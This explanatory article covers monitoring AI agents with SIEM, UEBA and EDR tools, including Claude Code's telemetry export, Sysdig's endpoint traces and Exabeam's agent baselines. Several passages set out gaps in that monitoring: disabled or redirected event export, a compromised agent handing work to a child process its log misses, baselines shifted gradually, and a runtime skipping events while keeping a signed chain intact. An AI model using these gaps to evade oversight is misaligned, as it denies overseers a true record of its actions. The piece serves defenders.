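# Monitoring AI agents with SIEM, UEBA and EDR tools: threshold alerts and behavioural anomaly detection

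## Security monitoring tools and the AI agents they now watch

Security monitoring means recording what people and programs do on an organisation's computers and searching those records for signs of an attack. Much of it relies on three kinds of tool. A SIEM (security information and event management) system gathers logs from many sources, searches them and raises alerts. UEBA (user and entity behaviour analytics) software learns the normal behaviour of each account or device and scores departures from it. An EDR (endpoint detection and response) sensor runs on a computer, records programs, files and connections, and can block them.

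Companies now also have to monitor AI agents, which are software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running commands or calling services, to reach a goal. An agent signs in, opens files and moves data much as an employee does, and some of that activity is recorded in the same logs. It is far from settled whether tools designed around employees and ordinary software can detect an agent that has gone wrong or that an attacker has taken over, and much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the tools.

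### How each tool reaches an alert

Security monitoring tools work from telemetry, the records of activity that a system emits or a sensor collects. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner governments, describes a SIEM as a tool that collects and centralises logs, then applies rules, filters and a predefined picture of business as usual. The simplest rule produces a threshold alert, which fires when a count, rate or score passes a set value, such as twenty failed logins on one account in five minutes. Other rules use correlation, which joins several events into one finding because they share an account, a machine or a period of time. To correlate events, the SIEM must first translate the records into common terms, since a firewall and a mail server may label the same network address differently.

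Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, the documentation for a feature of the company's SIEM product, describes software that profiles users, machines, network addresses and applications. The software compares each action with the user's history, with the behaviour of the user's peers (colleagues who share security groups or mailing lists) and with the organisation as a whole. It then scores the action from 0 to 10, with higher scores for more abnormal actions, but the score does not measure intent. UEBA also needs a threshold, because somebody has to choose the score above which an analyst reviews an action.

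EDR monitors individual machines. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a White House memorandum on the adoption of EDR across US federal agencies, describes it as continuous collection of data from workstations, phones and servers, combined with rule-based analysis and automated response. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, a companion to the Australian guidance, lists recently run commands, launched applications, downloads, scheduled tasks and network connections among the things EDR records. An analyst can use these records to rebuild the process tree, which shows which program started which. The same document puts EDR logs first in its loose ranking of what to feed a SIEM.

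An example shows how SIEM, UEBA and EDR tools differ. Suppose an employee in accounts types her password into a fake login page, and the attacker who set up the page uses the password that evening to enter the company's VPN, the encrypted gateway to its internal network. The VPN log records her user name, the time and the address of the connection, which is on another continent. She had signed in from the office forty minutes earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* lists this pattern, "impossible travel", as an example of anomalous behaviour, and a SIEM rule can catch it by comparing the two log entries.

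A careful attacker would rent a server in the employee's own city to avoid triggering the travel rule, but UEBA can still detect other unusual behaviour. The account signs in from an unfamiliar device at an hour when the employee has never worked, opens personnel files that nobody in the accounts department normally opens, and downloads a large volume of data. Each of these could be innocent, but together they raise the score.

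The EDR sensor runs on company machines, so it records nothing while the attacker works from his own computer and uses only web services. Once he moves to a company server and starts a command shell there, the process tree shows that a remote login started the shell and that the shell started a program that packs files into an archive. A rule may stop that program immediately.

None of this proves theft, since the employee may have flown to a conference, borrowed a laptop and been working to a deadline. According to the same guidance, every item on its list could be legitimate, and a human defender has to investigate.

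### What happens to an alert

That defender usually works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates alerts. John Hubbard, writing for the training organisation SANS, says that every SOC collects data, detects threats in it, triages the resulting alerts, investigates the ones that matter and responds to real threats. Larger teams divide this work by seniority. *What Is a Security Operations Center (SOC)?*, from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes a scheme in which triage specialists take the alerts first and escalate the serious ones to incident responders, who establish how far an attack has spread and contain it. The most experienced analysts, called threat hunters, form a further tier.

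To triage the stolen-password alert, an analyst might check whether the same alert has fired on this account before, read what the account did in the half-hour before and after it, and phone the employee. The analyst then gives a verdict. In *Alert Triage Process*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, the analyst escalates a true positive and closes a false positive with a note of the findings. The guide also includes the term "benign true positive", which usually means that the rule worked as written and the behaviour occurred but was authorised, as when an administrator runs a tool that intruders also favour. AI agents that do technical work are likely to produce many such alerts.

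If the responders conclude that it was theft, they end the attacker's sessions, reset the password and trace what was taken. Some companies automate part of this with a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which runs prepared steps such as revoking a credential or disconnecting a machine from the network. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that a badly configured platform may mistake regular behaviour for an attack and disrupt services by isolating the source.

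Security monitoring is limited by the time analysts have to investigate alerts. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites an earlier SANS survey, which found that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The SANS Institute's summary of the paper adds that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need almost 94 full-time analysts to give each alert ten minutes. That is 750 hours of work a day, or about 94 eight-hour shifts without breaks. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that the most common size for a fully staffed SOC is two to ten people. At ten minutes per alert, ten analysts all working the same day could investigate 480 alerts.

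These survey figures call for some caution. A company called TandemTrace sponsored the Fuchs paper, which argues for AI assistance in the SOC. The security vendor Vectra AI surveyed 1,450 security professionals and found a higher share of alerts unaddressed, 63 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*. The exact share is uncertain, but the surveys show that a large part of alerts gets no attention. Management can make this worse by counting closed tickets. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that this gives analysts a reason to dismiss alerts quickly as false positives instead of investigating them, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*.

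### What sets an AI agent apart

A draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. According to Microsoft's documentation for Entra, its identity service, an agent works in a loop, taking in information, reasoning about it and using the result to choose its next action, until it reaches the goal or a stopping point. A tool call is any action the agent takes through an interface given to it, such as reading a file or running a command. A session is one continuous run on a task and may contain many tool calls.

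*Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of the UEBA vendor Exabeam, points out that most employees keep predictable hours and use a steady set of applications, whereas an agent may legitimately work at three in the morning and call dozens of services within seconds. Odd hours and bursts of activity, two of the signs that gave away the password thief, therefore lose most of their value for monitoring agents.

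A scheduled script is even more regular. A backup job that starts at two every night runs the same commands in the same order, so almost any departure deserves a look. An agent given the same task on two nights may take different steps, because it chooses each step based on the last result. For this reason Sharad, in *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, a post promoting conference sessions by the SIEM vendor Splunk, calls an agent "not a faster script" and compares it to an insider. Sharad says that judging agents by human standards risks a flood of false positives, while judging them by standards meant for automation risks missing the real anomaly. That is plausible, but neither Sharad nor the Exabeam executive offers a measurement, and both work for companies that sell detection products.

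A service account also differs from an agent because it is a credential and does nothing by itself. It is one kind of non-human identity, an account or credential that software uses instead of a person. Other kinds include API keys (secret strings that let one program call another) and agents' own accounts. A backup script, a web server and an agent might each use a non-human identity, but agents also often work under a person's account, so a list of a company's non-human identities is a poor guide to its agents. An agent's account may also be short-lived. Microsoft contrasts ordinary application identities, which organisations expect to be stable and to have a known owner, with agents that exist for minutes or that an automated workflow creates and destroys thousands of times a day. An account that lasts ten minutes has no history from which to compute a baseline, the statistical description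 of earlier behaviour on which UEBA depends.

### Whose name is in the log

What monitoring tools can record about an agent depends on how the agent gets its access. Many agents borrow the permissions of the person they work for. In Microsoft's example, a support agent reads the tickets its signed-in user is allowed to read. A coding agent on a developer's laptop commonly goes further and runs under the developer's own login, so the operating system attributes every command to the developer. If files then vanish from a server, the login record alone cannot show whether the developer or the agent deleted them. The process tree may show this if an EDR sensor recorded the agent's program as the parent of the command.

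An agent can instead have its own account. An agent that summarises system events overnight, with nobody signed in, needs one, and some agents also get a user-style account with a mailbox and a calendar. A separate account lets a SIEM filter the agent's actions and lets UEBA build a profile of the agent without human activity mixed in. Microsoft advises against giving agents the regular accounts meant for staff, saying that sign-in policies written for people misfire and the detection of risky accounts gets worse. Microsoft charges for the alternative, a dedicated agent identity, but the objection to mixing two patterns of behaviour in one account would apply with any supplier. Booth and colleagues want logs to link each action to the non-human identity behind it, and they also want a link to the person who authorised the agent. For the second link, they ask industry how an organisation can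 bind an agent's actions to a person's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it.

Other agents run inside a provider's service, on computers where the customer has no EDR sensor. Employees can build such agents in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool that requires little programming. According to Microsoft, each agent gets an identity in the customer's directory, which lists its creator as the person responsible and logs its sign-ins as those of an AI agent. These logs don't show what the agent did between sign-ins, and the customer can monitor that activity only if the provider records it and shares the records. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that the provider bears much of the responsibility for logging when software is delivered as an online service.

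### Counting the errors

An invented example helps define a few measures for comparing monitoring systems. Suppose a company's agents run 102 sessions in a day, 100 harmless and 2 harmful. The monitoring system raises an alert on 5 of the harmless sessions and 1 of the harmful ones. The alert on the harmful session is a true positive, and the other 5 alerts are false positives. The harmful session without an alert is a false negative, and the 95 harmless sessions without alerts are true negatives.

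The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that raise an alert, here 5 per cent. Precision is the share of alerts that point to something harmful, here 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent. Both figures describe the same day, and they differ because harmless sessions vastly outnumber harmful ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 5 per cent false-positive rate even though analysts found nothing harmful behind five of every six alerts. A benign true positive also counts against precision, because it takes up an analyst's time without pointing to anything harmful. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that false positives remain the leading operational burden on security teams. They can cause alert fatigue, in which analysts who have closed a long run of empty alerts miss the real one or get to it late.

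Coverage is the share of agents, actions or kinds of harm that the monitoring can detect at all. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from 10 of the 12 servers managing its user accounts, and so has a blind spot on the other 2. Its coverage of those servers is 83 per cent. An attack on either unlogged server raises no alert and does not change the false-positive rate or the precision, so a team cannot find the gap by tracking only those figures.

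A company that uses these tools to monitor AI agents first needs to know whether they can identify an agent's activity separately from its user's. If they can, it needs to know whether a rule or a behavioural profile can distinguish the agent's normal work from abnormal work when both are fast, varied and carried out at night. It also needs to know whether anyone acts on the alerts in time. Deployments, tests and one intrusion from 2025 and 2026 give partial answers, starting with the most basic requirement, a record of what the agent did.

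## Sending a coding agent's activity to a SIEM: Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer types a request in a terminal, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished the task. It can also send records of this work to a SIEM. Anthropic's documentation for this feature, *Monitoring*, lists every record and field.

Claude Code exports three kinds of data through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording and sending data about how a program runs. Metrics are running totals, such as the number of sessions started. Events record individual actions, such as a prompt or a tool call. Traces, still in beta, link the steps of a task into a tree with timings. A SIEM mainly needs the events, because a detection rule has to refer to a particular action by a particular user.

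### Switching the export on

Claude Code sends no data to a customer's SIEM until someone configures it to do so by setting a few environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts). One turns telemetry on, one selects the export of events, and others give the protocol, the address of the receiving system and a password or token for it. A developer can set these variables on her own machine, but a company would normally put them in a managed settings file, which administrators distribute to all users.

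When an administrator sets the export destination in the managed file, Claude Code discards any conflicting destination that the developer has set. Before version 2.1.217, a developer could still redirect the events alone to another address. According to Anthropic, a developer's own setting can still switch the events off in current versions unless the administrator has also fixed the variable that selects them.

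### What the events contain

Claude Code defines more than twenty types of event. These are the most useful for security monitoring:

| Event | Claude Code logs it when | Main fields | Left out by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | the developer submits a request | length of the prompt | text of the prompt |
| `assistant_response` | the model returns text | length of the response, model | text of the response |
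| `tool_decision` | a person or a setting allows or refuses a tool call | tool, decision, source of the decision | command or other arguments |
| `tool_result` | a tool call finishes | tool, success, duration, size of input and result | command, file path, full error message |
| `api_request` | the agent calls the model | model, amount of text processed, estimated cost, request ID | content of the request |
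| `permission_mode_changed` | the rules for asking the developer's approval change | old mode, new mode, trigger | |
| `mcp_server_connection` | an external tool server connects, disconnects or fails | status, type of connection | server name, full error message |

The last row refers to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Events also include a session ID and the developer's email address if she has signed in with a Claude account. A prompt ID links each event to the request that led to it, so an analyst can retrieve everything the agent did in response to one request.

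The source of a decision helps separate the developer's choices from the agent's. One value means she clicked "yes" for this call, and another, `config`, means a setting allowed it without asking her. `config` covers company policy, her personal list of allowed commands and approvals she gave earlier in the session, and the event does not record which applied.

By default, the events omit the commands Claude Code runs, which makes them almost useless for detecting harmful ones. Claude Code runs shell commands through a tool called Bash. With the default settings, a command that deletes a directory and one that lists its contents produce the same kind of record, a successful Bash call with a duration and two sizes. Anthropic's example configuration for a SIEM therefore turns on `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`, which adds commands, file paths and other arguments. The events still exclude the tool's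 output, which appears only in traces, under a further setting, or in copies of the full requests to the model. No setting exports the model's extended thinking, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers.

### From the laptop to a rule

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to find out why a deployment script fails. The agent runs the script, reads the error and then prints the file that holds her cloud credentials. With tool details on, the last step would produce an event like this invented one, with shortened identifiers and only some of the fields:

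```
event.name:              tool_result
event.timestamp:         2026-10-05T14:02:11.000Z
session.id:              s-4471
prompt.id:               p-09
user.email:              mira@example.com
tool_name:               Bash
tool_use_id:             t-318
decision_source:         config
success:                 true
duration_ms:             412
tool_result_size_bytes:  310
tool_parameters:         { full_command: "cat ~/.aws/credentials" }
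```

By default, Claude Code sends its events in batches every five seconds. It can send them straight to the SIEM or to an OpenTelemetry Collector, a separate program that receives telemetry, can filter or relabel it, and passes it on.

The next step is field mapping. The command arrives inside a block of text in the `tool_parameters` field, so the SIEM has to extract it before a rule can search for it. The SIEM also has to copy `user.email` into the field that holds the user's name in its VPN and mail logs. Otherwise a search for everything Mira did that afternoon will leave out what the agent did under her name. Some suppliers have already done this work. The SIEM vendor Panther, for example, offers a ready-made intake for Claude Code logs and has customers test it by giving the agent a simple task and checking that events appear.

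The SIEM then stores the events in an index, which makes them searchable, and runs its rules against them. A rule for stolen credentials could look like this:

```
for each session.id:
    first  = a tool_result whose command or file path
             names a credential file
    second = a later tool_result whose command contains
             "curl" or "wget" and an unapproved address
    if second comes within 10 minutes of first:
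        raise an alert for user.email
        attach the session's events from that hour
```

The programs `curl` and `wget` transfer data over the internet. Requiring both steps reduces alerts, since a coding agent may have good reason to do either one alone. The rule would still fire when a developer asks the agent to test an upload to a new supplier, which is a benign true positive. It could also miss a real theft if the agent writes a short Python script that reads the credentials and uploads them, because the log might show only the command `python check_deploy.py`, which matches neither condition.

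This rule may also fire too late, after the data has left, because Claude Code logs a `tool_result` after the tool has run. Claude Code itself raises no alerts, and Anthropic leaves anomaly detection, baselines and correlation across sessions to the SIEM.

### The same kind of session in the endpoint record

An endpoint sensor could catch the Python script because it records what programs do on the machine, regardless of what the agent's log contains. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) took this approach for the security vendor Sysdig in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*. They ran Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI and recorded system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

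All three agents followed the usual loop, starting a temporary shell for each action and sending the result back to the model. In one captured session the loop ran five times in ten seconds. The developer saw a single reply, while the kernel recorded 64 program launches, several outgoing connections and a process tree several levels deep. Hernández and Lo Prete do not say which agent produced this trace.

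The 64 launches over five loops average about 13 per loop. The post gives no breakdown, but one command can easily start a dozen programs, for example when a test suite launches a compiler and several helpers. If this was a Claude Code session with one command per loop, the agent's own log would have contained about five `tool_result` events, and the other launches would appear only in the endpoint record.

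Endpoint records can also reveal attacks in which the agent takes no part. Claude Code keeps access tokens in a folder in the user's home directory, and any program running under the same account can read them. If malware copies the tokens, Claude Code has nothing to log, so Sysdig wrote a rule that fires when a program outside the agent's own process tree opens the folder. Another rule detects command-line options that disable an agent's safety controls at launch. Claude Code logs changes of permission mode during a session, but it may log no such event if the session starts with the controls off.

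To apply rules like these, the sensor has to recognise the agent. Claude Code runs on a JavaScript runtime called Bun, Codex CLI is a standalone program, and Gemini CLI runs on the same Node interpreter that many other tools use. Hernández and Lo Prete had to map each agent's installation paths and process ancestry separately. A later section covers the harder task of finding unregistered agents.

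The trace shows what a sensor can record, but it covers only one session, and the post gives no detection or false-positive rates for Sysdig's rules. A system-call record also leaves out the reason for an action. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Sysdig's sensor can record the file the agent opens as a result, but not the planted instruction or the model's response to it.

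### Joining the two records

An analyst investigating the printed credentials would want the agent's log for the developer's request and the approval, and the endpoint record for what happened afterwards on the machine. No single identifier links the two records. EDR records normally include the machine name, process ID and operating system user name, but the standard fields that Anthropic lists for Claude Code include neither a machine name nor a process ID.

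The analyst therefore has to match on user, time and command. In the sample event, the call finished at 14:02:11.000 after running for 412 milliseconds, so it began at about 14:02:10.588. The analyst looks up which login belongs to mira@example.com and searches the records from that user's laptop for a shell that Claude Code started at about that time with `cat ~/.aws/credentials` on its command line. The analyst can then follow the process tree from that shell to every program the command started.

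This works for an unusual command on one laptop with an accurate clock. It becomes unreliable if two of the developer's sessions run a routine command, such as `git status`, within the same second. The session ID does not help to tell them apart, because the endpoint sensor does not record it. If she uses the agent on both a laptop and a remote server, the email address does not show which machine to search. A tool that runs on somebody else's server starts no process on the laptop, so the sensor records only a network connection.

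The user key can also fail. If Claude Code connects with a plain API key or through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, the session has no Claude account, so the events carry no email address. They contain only the session ID and a random identifier that Claude Code creates on first use and stores in a file. If the file is deleted, Claude Code creates a new, unrelated identifier. For these installations, Anthropic tells administrators to attach the user's identity as a custom field. They could also add a machine name this way, which would remove one of the ambiguities.

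Traces offer a more exact link between processes and tool calls. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes each shell command an environment variable called `TRACEPARENT`, which contains an identifier for the tool call. Programs started by the command can inherit the variable, so a sensor that recorded it for each new process could make the match without comparing timestamps. However, tracing is off by default, and the company would have to check whether its EDR product collects environment variables.

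### What each source can and cannot record

Two other sources may have records of some of the agent's activity. The model provider receives every request the agent sends to the model, and a cloud platform keeps an audit log of actions on the company's cloud services. The table assumes that the company has turned on tool details in Claude Code.

| Source | Can record | Cannot record | Main weakness |
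|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own log | session, developer, tool calls with arguments, approvals | programs that a command starts in turn, actions of other software | the agent's host produces it and could omit events |
| Endpoint sensor | process tree, file access, network connections | approvals, reasons for an action, activity on other machines | needs a sensor on the machine |
| Provider's log | requests to the model and the model's replies | what the laptop did with a reply | the provider decides what to keep and share |
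| Cloud audit log | actions on cloud services, credential used, time | the prompt, actions outside that cloud | a borrowed credential hides the agent |

The provider receives much of what the events omit. According to Anthropic, each request to its model contains the whole conversation so far, including the results of earlier tool calls. Claude Code logs the request ID that Anthropic returns, so a company asking Anthropic about a session can identify the exact request. How much information the company receives depends on what the provider has stored and agreed to disclose.

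A cloud audit log matters once an agent uses credentials like those in the example. If the agent deletes a database with Mira's key, the audit log records the deletion and the key but, like a login record, may not show whether the agent or Mira did it. In that case, only the time and the key connect the deletion to a Claude Code session.

Some agents run where the company has no endpoint to monitor. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a programming kit for building agents, starts Claude Code in the background and passes instructions to it. Claude Code emits the telemetry, so an agent on a rented server can send the same events to the SIEM as one on a laptop. If the company controls the server, it may be able to install a sensor there too. Where a supplier hosts the agent, as with Google's Gemini Enterprise, the audit logs of the systems the agent accesses can supplement whatever data the supplier shares.

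### Events that never arrive

An agent can be active without any events reaching the SIEM. If the receiving system is down or its token has expired, Claude Code writes the error to a debug log on the laptop, where the SOC is unlikely to look. A developer may also have switched the export off.

A compromised agent adds a more serious problem, because the program that reports on the agent runs under the same account as the agent's commands. An attacker who controls the agent could have it start another program to carry out the rest of the attack. Claude Code's last event would then record the launch but not what the new program did. Hernández and Lo Prete make a similar argument about the safety controls built into agents, which run inside the process they are meant to restrict. They recommend recording at the kernel level, where the agent cannot interfere. Sysdig sells a product that does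 this, but the argument is sound as long as the agent lacks administrator rights, which could let it stop the sensor.

The company can check the endpoint sensor's record against the events in the SIEM. If the sensor records Claude Code running on a laptop for half an hour and the SIEM receives no events from that user, a rule can flag the gap. This check needs only the user, the program and an approximate time, so it avoids the difficulty of matching individual commands.

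Claude Code also numbers its events, so a gap in the numbers may mean that a record was lost. But Anthropic intends the numbers only for sorting, and they restart at zero with each new process. A transcript on the laptop records the session more fully, but Claude Code deletes it after 30 days by default. Investigators can use shared identifiers to match the transcript to the SIEM's events. However, the agent's commands run under an account that can normally alter the transcript too.

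### Private data and storage

Each setting that makes the events more useful also copies more private material into the SIEM. Developers paste customer records, error logs and passwords into prompts. With tool details on, Claude Code also exports the full text of every shell command, which can contain passwords too. Anthropic advises customers to filter or redact sensitive values in the system that receives the events. A Collector can do this before the events reach the SIEM's index. If passwords aren't removed, every analyst with access to the SIEM can search for them.

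Turning on logging of prompt text also turns on logging of the model's responses, unless the administrator explicitly keeps the responses off. Commands and file paths may be enough for routine detection, but an investigator who suspects prompt injection needs the text that the agent read, which is also the most likely to contain private data. A company could leave that text out of the SIEM and collect the transcript from the laptop when an alert justifies it, provided it acts within the 30 days.

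Storage costs also favour leaving the full text out. Suppose a company has 200 developers whose agents each make 300 tool calls a day, or 60,000 calls in total. Each call produces a `tool_decision` and a `tool_result`. If there is also one `api_request` per call, that makes 180,000 events a day. At an assumed 2 kilobytes each, these events take up 360 megabytes a day, or about 8 gigabytes over a month of 22 working days.

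The company could also log the full requests and responses. Claude Code cuts each one off at about 60 kilobytes by default. Requests contain the whole conversation, so in long sessions most will reach that limit. If all 60,000 requests do, they add 3.6 gigabytes a day. Responses averaging 4 kilobytes add another 0.24 gigabytes. With the events included, the total is 4.2 gigabytes a day, nearly twelve times the volume of the events alone.

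Much of the extra text is repeated from earlier requests. In a session of 100 requests where each adds 5 kilobytes of new text, the first request is 5 kilobytes long, the second 10 and the last 500. Stored in full, the requests total 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 25,250 kilobytes, or about 25 megabytes, of which about half a megabyte is distinct. The 60-kilobyte limit reduces the volume but may cut off the latest part of the conversation, which an investigator is likely to need most.

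Endpoint sensors add more records to store. If each of the 60,000 tool calls started 13 programs, as in the Sysdig trace, the sensors would record 780,000 launches a day, more than four times the number of agent events. One ten-second trace is a weak basis for an average, and many tool calls start no program, so a company should measure its own agents before budgeting for storage.

### Common formats

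The credential rule above works only for Claude Code, because it uses Claude Code's names for events and fields. A company that also uses Codex CLI or Gemini CLI would need another version for each, unless the products or the SIEM translate their records into a common format. Three efforts to define such a format are under way, at different stages.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI set standard names for data such as the model, the tool and the amount of text processed. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents, and the project still marked it as in development in April 2026. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the AI infrastructure vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June and that the new repository had no official release by 21 August.

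The conventions' field names are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, notes that version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Claude Code's traces still use the old name, according to Anthropic's documentation. Its security events mostly use Anthropic's own field names, so even a SIEM that fully supports the conventions would need a separate mapping for those events.

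The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) was designed for security records of all kinds. Version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added fields for AI operations, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The fields cover the model, the amount of text processed and the role of each participant in an exchange. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a third-party rendering of the schema, was based on a development version of 1.9.0 in May. It shows that the AI fields can be attached to records of API calls, database activity and process launches.

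The last of these could put the model's name and the process tree in one record. But an endpoint sensor that records a shell starting cannot fill in the model's name unless the agent provides it, so the SIEM would still have to join the agent's and the sensor's records first.

The third effort, *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), proposes an equivalent of UEBA for agents, with a common event format and a way to share baselines. It has much less standing than its formal language suggests, because it is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. Raza Sharif of the company CyberSecAI submitted it alone in April 2026, and the IETF's status page for that version does not show that any standards process has adopted it. A revision of 26 August remains valid until 27 February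 2027.

The draft's most useful idea is a way to detect missing and altered events. Every event carries a digital signature, a sequence number and a hash of the previous event (a short fingerprint computed from its content). If somebody deletes event 14,824, event 14,825 still contains its hash, so the receiving system can detect the break. Claude Code's plain counter does not protect against deliberate changes in this way. However, the chain protects only events that have been recorded. In Sharif's design, the host runtime, the environment in which the agent executes, records the events. A compromised runtime could skip a harmful action and give the next number to the next harmless one, which would leave the chain intact.

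The draft would also solve only part of the joining problem. It requires each event to identify the host runtime, which Claude Code's standard fields do not. But timestamps are in whole seconds, and the Sysdig trace averaged more than six program launches a second, so matching by time alone would often leave several candidates.

Sharif's draft maps events to three established log formats so that existing SIEM products can take them in. Syslog, a general format for system messages, carries the whole event as one encoded block, which the SIEM has to decode before a rule can search its fields. CEF and LEEF, which were designed for SIEM products, carry the event as named fields. Each CEF record also has a severity from 0 to 10, based on how far the event departs from the agent's baseline.

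Organisations could exchange those baselines as signed files with an expiry date, so that an agent moved to a new environment would keep its history. Sharif lets each supplier decide how to weight the parts of the score, such as the rate of events and the choice of tools. Two products could therefore assign different severities to the same event, even with the same baseline, and a company that set its alert threshold at 7 for one product would have to choose a new threshold for the other.

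## Behavioural baselines for agents: Exabeam's Agent Behavior Analytics

A SIEM rule can search an agent's log for a predefined sequence, such as reading a credential file and then uploading data. UEBA software instead compares an account's behaviour with its own past, so in principle it can detect misuse nobody anticipated. This method depends on the agent having a normal pattern to learn. Several vendors now sell it for AI agents, including Exabeam, which calls its version Agent Behavior Analytics and has published a fairly detailed account of how it works and its limitations.

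### How a baseline becomes a score

UEBA software starts with features, the aspects of behaviour it measures for each entity. For the accounts employee in the stolen-password example, these might include her working hours, her devices, the databases she opens and the number of files she downloads in a day. For a numerical feature, the software can compute the average and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the average. If she averages 20 downloads a day with a standard deviation of 5, a day with 45 downloads is (45 − 20) / 5 = 5 standard deviations above her average. For a list, such as the databases she has opened, the software checks whether an item is new.

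According to Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a 2026 white paper, most baselines need about 14 days of activity. Individual rules may need 7, 14 or 28 days of history, or none. A rule that depends on the baseline cannot fire until the learning period ends. Microsoft gives a typical training period of 7 to 21 days for one family of anomaly rules in Sentinel, its SIEM. According to Microsoft, Sentinel's UEBA feature looks back over a set period for each activity and recalculates the baseline every time it uses it. The baseline can therefore follow gradual changes in an employee's work, but a patient attacker can also shift it by doing a little more each day.

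New behaviour may also be ordinary for the job. If the employee opens the supplier ledger for the first time but four of her colleagues use it daily, the event is hardly surprising. Sentinel finds her closest peers with a weighting method borrowed from text search. According to Microsoft, the method gives smaller groups more weight, so two people on a five-person payroll list are closer peers than two people who share only the all-staff list.

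Exabeam then adds up the risk points for these departures. It opens a case, a single file for the analyst to investigate, when several detections fall within a set time window and their total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 40, and a new device adds 10 points, an unusual hour 10 and the 45 downloads 25. None of these would open a case alone, but together they would. The points here are invented. In a real product, the vendor or customer sets them based on what they judge to matter.

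### Baselines for software before AI agents

UEBA products still broadly follow the intrusion-detection model that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in 1987. Her model keeps a historical profile of each user, matches every new audit record with the right profile, updates the profile and reports anomalies. A separate set of rules detects known kinds of misuse.

Most early systems profiled people, but Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) built baselines for programs in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They recorded a running program's system calls and stored in a database which calls followed which within a short window. If a normal trace begins `open, read, mmap, mmap`, the database records that, after `open`, `read` may come one step later and `mmap` two or three steps later. In their worked example, replacing one call in a trace of eight produced 4 mismatches out of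 a possible 18, or 22 per cent.

Their main test program was sendmail, which delivers email. They sent it 112 artificial messages that varied in length, content, forwarding and other respects, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, this activity produced a database of only about 1,500 entries. When they compared other common programs with that database, roughly 5 to 32 per cent of those programs' sequences were abnormal. The method also detected several common attacks on sendmail.

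The method worked because sendmail's normal behaviour is repetitive. Forrest and colleagues pointed out that if every possible sequence turned up in normal use, the software could never detect an anomaly. They had chosen privileged system programs partly because the range of behaviour of these programs is limited and stable. They also expected that an intruder who had obtained another user's password would be hard to detect.

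Both limits apply to AI agents. A coding agent with shell access can start almost any program on the machine, depending on the task, so a baseline of its system calls would have to cover much of what the computer can do. An agent can also cause harm while using valid credentials. Any regular patterns would have to be found at a higher level, such as in the databases the agent opens or the addresses it sends data to.

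### What Exabeam built

Exabeam introduced its first analytics for agents in September 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Exabeam helps teams assess their security posture around AI usage*. The analytics relied on an integration with Google's agent platform, now called Gemini Enterprise. *Seeing the Invisible* (Povolny, 2025), an article by an Exabeam vice president published the following month, described the two data sources. Gemini Enterprise logs record who used an agent, when, from where and with which tools. Model Armor, a Google filter for prompts and responses, records violations such as exposed personal data and can block or redact the text.

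Exabeam proposed to use these sources to learn each agent's usual prompt types, tool choices, outcomes and token volume (tokens are the units in which a model processes text). Much of this was still in preparation, and Povolny told interested customers to ask about custom rules while the company worked on default ones.

A release on 6 January 2026 added ready-made detections. *Exabeam Agent Behavior Analytics* (Chelmo, 2026) lists five examples, all based on guardrail violations, which are prompts or responses that break a rule the AI platform enforces. One fires on any violation and another on an abnormal number of them. The other three fire on a first violation for a user, either alone or in the context of a department or organisation. They could reveal an employee who has started trying to trick an agent into ignoring its restrictions. None of the five would detect an agent that copies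 the wrong database without violating a guardrail.

The white paper divides agents into three tiers according to how closely they are tied into a company's systems:

| Tier | Examples | Whose identity the logs show | Main signals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolated agents | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot | usually the user's | spikes in prompts or tokens, guardrail violations, unusual tool calls | logs cover only the exchange between user and agent |
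| 2. Integrated agents | Claude Code, custom workflow agents | a mixture of service accounts, API keys and user credentials | unusual workflow, inconsistent credentials, unexpected data access | one agent's activity is split among several identities |
| 3. Digital workers | Devin, OpenClaw | the agent's own user account | the existing UEBA rules for people, plus AI-specific rules | the account needs a learning period and consistent use |

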